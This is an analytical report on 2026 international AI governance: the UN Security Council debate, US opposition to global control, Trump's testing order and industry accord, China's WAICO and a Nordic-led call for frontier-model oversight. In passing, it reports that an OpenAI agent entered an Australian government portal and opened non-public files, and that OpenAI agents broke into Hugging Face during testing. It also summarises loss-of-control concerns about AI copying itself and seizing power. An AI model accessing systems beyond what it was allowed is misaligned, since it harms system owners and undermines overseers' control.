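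For the United States, Kratsios repeated Trump's rejection of global control. According to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026), he said that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He wanted each country to write its own laws and the UN to share good practice. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he listed what the US government already does, including work with frontier companies on testing new models and cybersecurity clearinghouses that coordinate fixes for vulnerabilities.

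Kratsios also argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". This is a reasonable warning against detailed rules from diplomats. But common tests and incident reports, which Amodei and Altman had just asked for, would help governments understand the technology. If nobody understands it well, that also weakens the case for building it as fast as possible.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said countries should give equal weight to development and security. This put China closer to France and Britain than to the United States, though he spoke in general terms.

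Russia's deputy ambassador, Aleksandr Repkin, said the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, RAPSI reports in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He argued that Western countries dominate the Council and would use it to protect their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard. He also objected that France's paper for the meeting treated military and civilian AI only as a source of risk. Russia wanted states to hold talks by consensus, and it wanted poorer countries to have fair access to AI.

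His point about seats is fair, and many developing countries have made it for decades. The fear that the West would impose its rules is less convincing, because Russia can veto any binding decision of the Council. Repkin preferred the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which had produced a consensus report in early September with a working definition and some measures for human control. However, according to Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), The Washington Post found that Russia and the United States had effectively blocked work on a binding agreement there and had several passages on human control removed. Mosregtoday reports that in a later Council debate, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said he saw no convincing grounds for extra limits on military AI. Like Guterres, he held that technology is not dangerous in itself, but he used the idea to argue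 against new restrictions rather than for oversight, as Guterres had.

The meeting ended with no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Two permanent members of the Security Council opposed new rules from the Council, so France had no realistic way to get binding ones. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York about the OpenAI agent that had got into a government portal in June and opened non-public files. The portal held statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

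### Which dangers, and which remedies?

| Danger | Who stressed it | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Guterres, Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Stubb | Responsible pacing, licensing, common tests, incident reports |
| Misuse by terrorists or hostile states | Amodei, Burnham, Miliband | A ban on AI for biological weapons, stronger cyber defences, work against disinformation |
| Too much power in a few companies | Guterres, Lula, Macron, Altman | Regulation of big technology firms, public capacity to audit models |
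| Unequal access to AI | Lee, Delangue, Repkin | A global AI hub, more transparency, fair access for poorer countries |
| Machines that decide to kill | Guterres | No place for such weapons |
| Losing the race, or accepting a global regulator | Trump, Kratsios | Faster development under national laws |

The speakers disagreed more about who should be in charge of AI testing than about testing itself. Kratsios was proud of his government's tests with frontier companies, and Miliband said that Britain's AI Security Institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States on safety. Britain wants this work to grow into shared global standards, while the United States wants each government to decide for itself what to do with the results.

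The US government was also more flexible about agreements outside the UN. The Times of Israel reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security before Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September. Such a system would be close to what Guterres had in mind when he brought up the Cold War, but it would involve two governments and no independent oversight.

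## Why does the United States government reject international control of AI?

The Trump administration mainly argues that the United States is in a race with China, that foreign bodies have no right to govern American technology, that safety rules protect big companies and invite censorship, and that Washington already has the powers it needs. These arguments vary in quality. The sovereignty argument, for example, is strong against a world regulator but weak against the UN's scientific panel, which cannot regulate anyone. The administration is also less united than its speeches suggest. In May 2026, three hours before the ceremony, Trump called off the signing of an order on testing frontier models. He signed a milder version twelve days later.

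### What changed in 2025

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. President Biden had already ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His administration also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and launched a declaration on military AI, which Greece's prime minister praised in the Security Council in September 2025, according to a United Nations transcript. None of these measures put an American company under foreign authority. Biden was also stricter than Trump about chip exports, and in his last days in office he announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

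Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office and later dropped the chip limits. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President Vance set out four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and helping workers (Mintz, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, 2025). He said nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but also said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

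### The race with China

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), begins by describing a race for "global dominance". It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the most economic and military power.

A serious argument for rejecting international control is that rules slow down only those who obey them. Courts, journalists and whistleblowers might expose a breach by an American company, while outsiders have no proven way to check what a Chinese laboratory is training. If AI will soon determine which country is militarily stronger, a treaty that only one side kept could be worse than no treaty.

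This is a good argument against an agreement that nobody can verify, but it doesn't rule out one that both sides could check. Racing also has dangers. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that competition is pushing developers into unsafe decisions whose harms fall on the public, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

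The administration's chip policy is hard to reconcile with its talk of a race. By May 2026, it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of the main model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of a weaker chip in 2025 by saying they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence might help Nvidia keep its customers, but if computing power decides the race, selling so much of it to China could reduce the American lead more than a few weeks of safety testing would.

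The Action Plan also promises to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Steptoe, a law firm, reads this as a call for the United States to participate actively so that China does not fill the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan* points out that this requires money and staff, which the administration has been cutting. According to Brookings, the United States took part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva only at the working level. A White House adviser spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth.

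### Sovereignty and the UN

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contains the fullest statement of the sovereignty argument. Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and he dismissed international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The same month, an American diplomat told the General Assembly that governing AI was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", the Star Tribune reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

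The United States has more reason than most countries to worry about international control of AI. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, but only one of 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. Binding rules written by a UN body would fall mainly on American companies, and American voters could not remove the people who wrote them.

The panel before the General Assembly only writes reports, but the American delegate called it a "significant overreach" and told the UN to focus on its core missions, including international peace and security, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Yet Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI five months earlier in the Security Council, the body responsible for peace and security, and did so again there in September 2026.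 The administration could reply that weak bodies tend to gain powers over time. This does happen, but governments would have to vote for those powers, and the United States could veto any that came from the Security Council.

Spain's delegate answered that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can manage alone. For example, an agent from the American company OpenAI opened non-public files in an Australian government portal. Australia's sovereignty did not prevent this, and American law gives Australians no say in how OpenAI tests its agents. The United States may also need help from abroad. Axios (2025) warned that the country could be left outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters.

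### Who gains from safety rules?

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that central control imposed in the name of safety could lead to tyranny. He cited nuclear power as an example of excessive caution, saying the world had left its potential unrealised for decades.

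He has a point about established companies, but legislators can deal with much of the problem by exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Few start-ups could afford a training run that large. The administration's own alternative also gives established companies a lot of influence. Under their September 2026 accord with the administration, these companies will meet regularly to set best practices for the industry.

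The Action Plan criticizes vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas", and Chinese companies that try to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). China and Russia both censor heavily and would help write any UN rules, so it is reasonable to fear censorship from rules on what chatbots may say. That fear is much less relevant to testing whether a model can help someone make a virus or can break out of its network.

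Developing countries mostly disagreed with Kratsios about the UN. Many voted for the panel, and Uruguay, speaking for their bloc, asked for a fair part in shaping AI's future. In reply, Kratsios offers them American technology and help paying for it.

### What cooperation does Washington accept?

The United States cooperates readily on trade and supply, and will sign texts with dozens of governments when it agrees with the contents. In 2025 it started a programme to export American AI, and in New Delhi Kratsios added loans from several American agencies, technical volunteers through the Peace Corps, and work on standards for AI agents. Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the European Union. At the group's second summit, 34 other nations joined the United States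 in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

The United States also makes bilateral deals. A technology agreement with Britain in September 2025 covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and provides for cooperation between the two governments' AI testing institutes. The two countries also work together on cyber defence. Japan and South Korea signed similar agreements with the United States the following month. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing joint work on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. He said it had not yet decided how far to go. The United States has also talked with China about notification of serious AI incidents.

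Critics doubt that the export programme is a partnership. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that governments worried about their independence may prefer Chinese models they can download and control themselves. Kratsios replies that no country can build every part of AI alone, and he promised buyers of American infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." That promise became harder to believe in the summer of 2026, when the US government put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Participants in a Brookings discussion said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

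### Powers at home, and a postponed order

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the most moderate version of the administration's position. According to Mint, he said that the government has to protect the country if AI causes harm, but that the United States must not fall behind. His position depends on the government being able to detect danger early and act on it.

Its main instrument is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against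 people who use AI to break into computers. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. His chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the national cyber director and Kratsios had worked on it, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that some company executives were already flying to Washington when the White House cancelled the ceremony. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing in practice and hand China the lead. Trump told reporters he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead. Someone familiar with the decision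 said the order was "just something doomers wanted", "doomers" being a mocking name for people who expect an AI catastrophe.

Technology companies had broadly supported testing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), so the dispute was not the usual one between business and regulators. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other figures on the nationalist right had asked the president to make testing compulsory.

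The final order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 and gave the Commerce secretary a consultative role, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Axios also reported that it was unclear whether the draft would let a developer show a model to an allied government for its own safety tests while Washington was examining it. The signed text does not mention allied governments, an important omission for Britain, whose institute tests American models.

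Sacks's concern about licensing had some basis. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one, and that a developer that takes part may release its model later than one that does not. But they argue that without an order, officials would still get access to models through private arrangements with no stable rules. They conclude that this administration will accept nothing stronger than voluntary measures, though these should be the minimum.

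The order leaves large gaps. It judges models by their hacking ability, so it does not deal directly with biological weapons or loss of control. Brookings notes that the order sets no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond deciding whether a model is covered. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it is unclear how these fit with the order. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There may be good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, but with the whole framework hidden, outsiders have little basis for sharing the administration's confidence in it.

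On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) identifies it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the results. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify" these steps in law over time. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had previously distrusted outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI. The accord was therefore a real change of attitude, but it has no legal force, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised independent evaluation.

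### Washington against the states

The administration also opposes state regulation of AI within the United States. After the Senate refused in July 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, Trump tried to restrict them by executive order. In December he told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that only Congress can override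 state laws in this way.

Companies reasonably complain about facing fifty sets of state rules. Their trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about productivity.

The administration's argument would be stronger if it had a federal law to replace the state ones. California already requires frontier developers to report some safety incidents, and it has worked with New York on a shared definition of an incident. These states are doing on a small scale what Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council to do for the world. In November, governors of both parties proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states keep their powers to protect consumers,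 workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

Federal agencies are sometimes tougher on AI companies than the White House is. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It can act without a new AI law if a company has misled customers about safety, but it can do much less if the company is honest about the danger of what it is building.

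### Safety rules or international bodies?

The administration has most consistently resisted giving anyone outside the federal executive a fixed power to delay or stop an American model. That includes the UN, California and, so far, a federal licensing agency bound by its own rules. An objection to foreign control alone would give it little reason to sue American states or rule out licensing at home. It does not appear to object to safety measures as such, since it tests models, endorses audits and held up the release of Fable 5.

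Another explanation is that the policy depends on whom Trump spoke to last. Frazier and Rozenshtein think this describes the cancelled signing, and it probably does, but it does not explain the US position at the UN, which has hardly changed since September 2025. US officials there have rejected "centralized control", in those or similar words, through a year of incidents, while domestic policy shifted towards testing and audits. A foreign government would therefore have a better chance of securing an agreement to share test results between national agencies than one to send inspectors to California.

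Congress may change domestic policy further. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A new House caucus on AI safety has leaders from both parties. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, but her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. An earlier version would have blocked some state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wants states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks.

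The new majority will have much less influence over international policy. The president decides whether to negotiate a treaty, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote, which would take 67 senators if all were present. Overriding a veto of a domestic AI law takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. From January, Democrats will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and attach conditions to spending bills, but they will need the support of many Republicans, or of Trump himself, to make any commitment that binds the United States abroad.

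## What does China want from international AI rules?

China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI rules and developing countries to have equal access to the technology. It also wants each state to decide what AI may say on its own territory, and it opposes American limits on chip exports. Like the United States, it has not accepted an international AI rule that would bind its own developers. But its officials talk about the risk of losing control of AI far more readily than Trump's do, and President Xi Jinping raised it himself in a public speech in July 2026.

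### From principles to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It says that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that companies must respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that cut others off from the AI supply chain. It also asks for testing based on levels of risk, says AI must always stay under human control, and supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI.

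In July 2024, China proposed a General Assembly resolution that put the part about access into a UN text. The resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors. It leaves out military AI and objects to export controls by calling for a non-discriminatory business environment, wording mild enough that even the United States could accept it. China then formed a group of friendly countries to promote the resolution and published its own capacity-building plan, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026).

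A broader document followed in July 2025. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good". Most of the plan concerns infrastructure, data, open-source software, standards and energy. Its safety section proposes risk assessments, emergency responses and shared information about threats. The plan also backs the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. At the Shanghai conference where the plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed creating a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

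### WAICO's members and powers

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later. By November, 38 countries had signed.

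SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's first 37 members, of which 16 are in Asia and 13 in Africa. The three it counts as European are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. No G7 or EU member has joined, nor has India. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Their share of the world's people is closer to two-fifths, and more than four in ten people in member countries live in China.

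A Council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, its three priorities are building AI skills and capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. None of this involves inspecting laboratories or stopping a dangerous model.

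WAICO could still have a lot of influence without the power to give orders. If a country's engineers train on Chinese models and its ministries buy systems that meet Chinese standards, switching to another supplier later will be expensive. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

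So far, China has offered fairly little through the AI governing body it established. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about 1,000 places a year for countries that hold most of the world's population.

WAICO was also still being set up in late 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准* (2026) reports that three days later Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and that preparations for the organisation were continuing. A Russian government decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества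 в области ИИ* (2026).

Members have already begun using WAICO to promote their own causes. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Its delegation also condemned American and Israeli military use of AI. The UN's panel and Dialogue cannot cover military uses of AI.

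WAICO conflicts somewhat with China's wish to keep the UN at the centre. In 2023 China supported an institution within the UN framework, but WAICO is outside the UN system, has its seat in China and has the Chinese government as its treaty's depositary. Beijing says WAICO will help the UN. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The two can coexist, but China now has a second forum for when the UN's 193 members don't agree with it.

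China has tried to recruit more widely. In October it invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), although the EU had already joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States in November. The American administration regards the UN's scientific panel as an overreach, so it is unlikely to accept. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive, but wants a broader range of countries to sign before she believes it is working.

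### Equal access and national sovereignty

Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that countries should not stretch the idea of national security in AI or put their own security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He was objecting mainly to American policy, which since 2022 has restricted China's purchases of advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

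China's stated reason is fairness to developing countries, but it also has the most to gain. The restrictions are aimed at China, and most WAICO members could not afford a large cluster of advanced chips even if Washington let anyone buy them. The argument still has some merit for those members, because Biden's last chip rule and Trump's hold on Fable 5 both showed that access to American technology is uncertain. A government with no AI companies of its own could reasonably want a second supplier.

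The sovereignty argument is partly about technology. In October 2026 Guo said that China respects every country's "digital sovereignty" and that all countries should gain the basic ability to develop their own AI. Kratsios makes a similar argument for the United States, but the two governments draw opposite conclusions about the UN. China usually has plenty of support in the General Assembly, where developing countries hold most of the votes, while the United States fears being outvoted there.

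Sovereignty also means control over content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require chatbots that serve the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that endangers national unity. If every state may set such rules for itself, other countries have no grounds to object to Chinese censorship. But China has not always extended this principle to others. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, gives the example of Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

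### What Chinese officials mean by losing control

In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control, including the possibility that future AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take power from people. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

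Xi's speech in July 2026 carried more political weight. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, says it was his first known use of "loss of control" about AI specifically. Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring and an emergency response system. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group finds it notable that he mentioned "inherent and secondary" risks prominently, because Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end of their AI speeches. An inherent risk would come from the system itself, such as a flaw in how a model works, and a secondary risk would come from the effects of using it.

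Analysts disagree about what Xi fears. Arcesati thinks his wording could reflect a growing worry about unpredictable AI, but she sees no clear sign that Chinese leaders share safety researchers' concern about alignment. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broader idea of human control that includes keeping human judgement and power. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that human control in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

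These fears are compatible. A party that tries to supervise anything that can shape opinion or organise people has its own reasons to fear software that nobody can supervise. But the party would presumably be satisfied with a powerful model that reliably obeyed it, while Pope Leo's objection to a few people choosing an AI's morality would still apply to such a model.

### Why China backs UN bodies but not mandatory safeguards

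The mostly European statement of September 2026 warned that AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it, UNN reported. China has said much the same but did not join the statement. The following month, its officials again called for human control, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked for a widely supported governance framework as soon as possible. UNN does not report China's reason for staying out, so any explanation has to be inferred from China's other positions.

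China would most likely object to making the rules mandatory. The UN panel publishes findings and the Global Dialogue produces summaries, so China can support both without giving anyone a say over its laboratories. Compulsory safeguards for the most advanced models would affect very few countries, including China, and could slow Chinese companies as they try to catch up with American ones. China told the Security Council that development and security deserve equal weight, which allows it to refuse a rule that it thinks would hold back development too much.

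China's record at the AI summits fits this explanation. Seoul was the only summit where it signed nothing, and ministers there promised to work on thresholds for severe risks. Who wrote the September statement probably mattered too, because China's proposals give developing countries a large part in making the rules, and the statement was a mainly European initiative that did not. Under either explanation, Beijing could still believe the danger is real.

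### Talks with the United States

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

The main result came that November in Lima, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding is political, has no means of checking compliance, and covers only the final decision. A president could still have only a few minutes to respond to a missile warning based on an AI system's analysis of radar data, with little reason to doubt it. Neither government seems to have wanted to automate the decision anyway, so they gave up little. But they made the promise at the height of the chip dispute, so their rivalry did not prevent an agreement on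 a risk where an accident would hurt both.

Another dispute in the July 2026 talks concerned distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so much, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

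Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. The dispute makes cooperation on safety harder because useful information about a model's dangers can also show a competitor how the model works. The incident notifications that officials discussed before Trump and Xi met in September would reveal much less about how models work.

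On 26 September, two days after their leaders met, the governments announced a dialogue on AI. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* describes the dialogue as a pragmatic attempt to set limits on an accelerating technology war. Like the 2024 dialogue, it commits the two sides only to talking. Lu thinks AI safety may be one of the few areas where their interests are starting to overlap.

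### Concern about safety, or a bid for influence?

The timing of China's campaign supports the second reading. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model just before Xi launched WAICO. The model ranked in the top three on one index of AI performance, cost much less to run than its American competitors, and was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and modify it. Chatham House argues that China's bid to write the rules would have little influence without such models. Schaefer thinks their popularity gives Beijing an opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

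Open weights are also hard to reconcile with great concern about misuse. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it, and users can train away its refusals to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Xi nevertheless repeated his support for open-source AI in July. But a government that only wanted influence would not need to talk about loss of control, since most of the countries it is courting care more about access. Lu combines the two motives, suggesting that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has to take shared dangers seriously if it wants others to accept its leadership.

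China's domestic rules are strict, but they mostly address other dangers. The 2023 rules require companies to register many public chatbots and assess their security, and since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company has not offered to the public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing, a stage that rules like these would not have covered. Lu says China still makes only modest demands of the underlying models. Schaefer expects more testing before release and tighter limits on what companies may publish.

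In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas but let foreigners keep using them through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licences for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

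The draft weakens China's case against American controls because it also restricts technology unilaterally, partly on security grounds. It is mixed evidence of China's motives. Restricting overseas deployment while allowing access through an app makes sense for safety, because a company that runs the model itself can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but it makes equal sense as a way to keep valuable technology at home. The controls on computing clusters are stronger evidence of a competitive motive, because a method for linking thousands of chips would greatly help a competing laboratory but be of little use to a terrorist.

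## What do other governments want?

Most governments have no leading AI company to regulate, so they have to make requests of the United States, China or the companies themselves. In September 2026, twenty countries, just over half of them European, asked for models to be tested, incident reports to be shared and perhaps an international institution to be created. Many developing countries care more about computing power, skills and a part in writing the rules. The two sets of demands overlap, and South Africa has made both. None of these governments can easily make the United States or China agree.

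### What the September statement would require

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the statement on 21 September, the day before world leaders began speaking at the General Assembly. The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, and the others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*.

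The leaders asked companies for open safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

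The statement's wording is weaker than the call for binding safety measures described in AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). A company can drop a test it imposes on itself, so making the test binding would take a law, which the leaders did not promise to pass. The statement also leaves the thresholds undefined and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

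The institution is the most ambitious idea. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors to check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, while the statement proposes only to "explore" a body that would help with verification. The thresholds could still be useful, because governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a warning and would meet when a model became able to do something dangerous, without waiting for it to do so. That would ease the UN panel's evidence dilemma a little. But somebody has to measure the capability, and developers currently hold most of the results.

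Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that his country signed because the risks cross borders and the safeguards must too, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Australia had a more specific reason, since an OpenAI agent had already got into one of its government portals.

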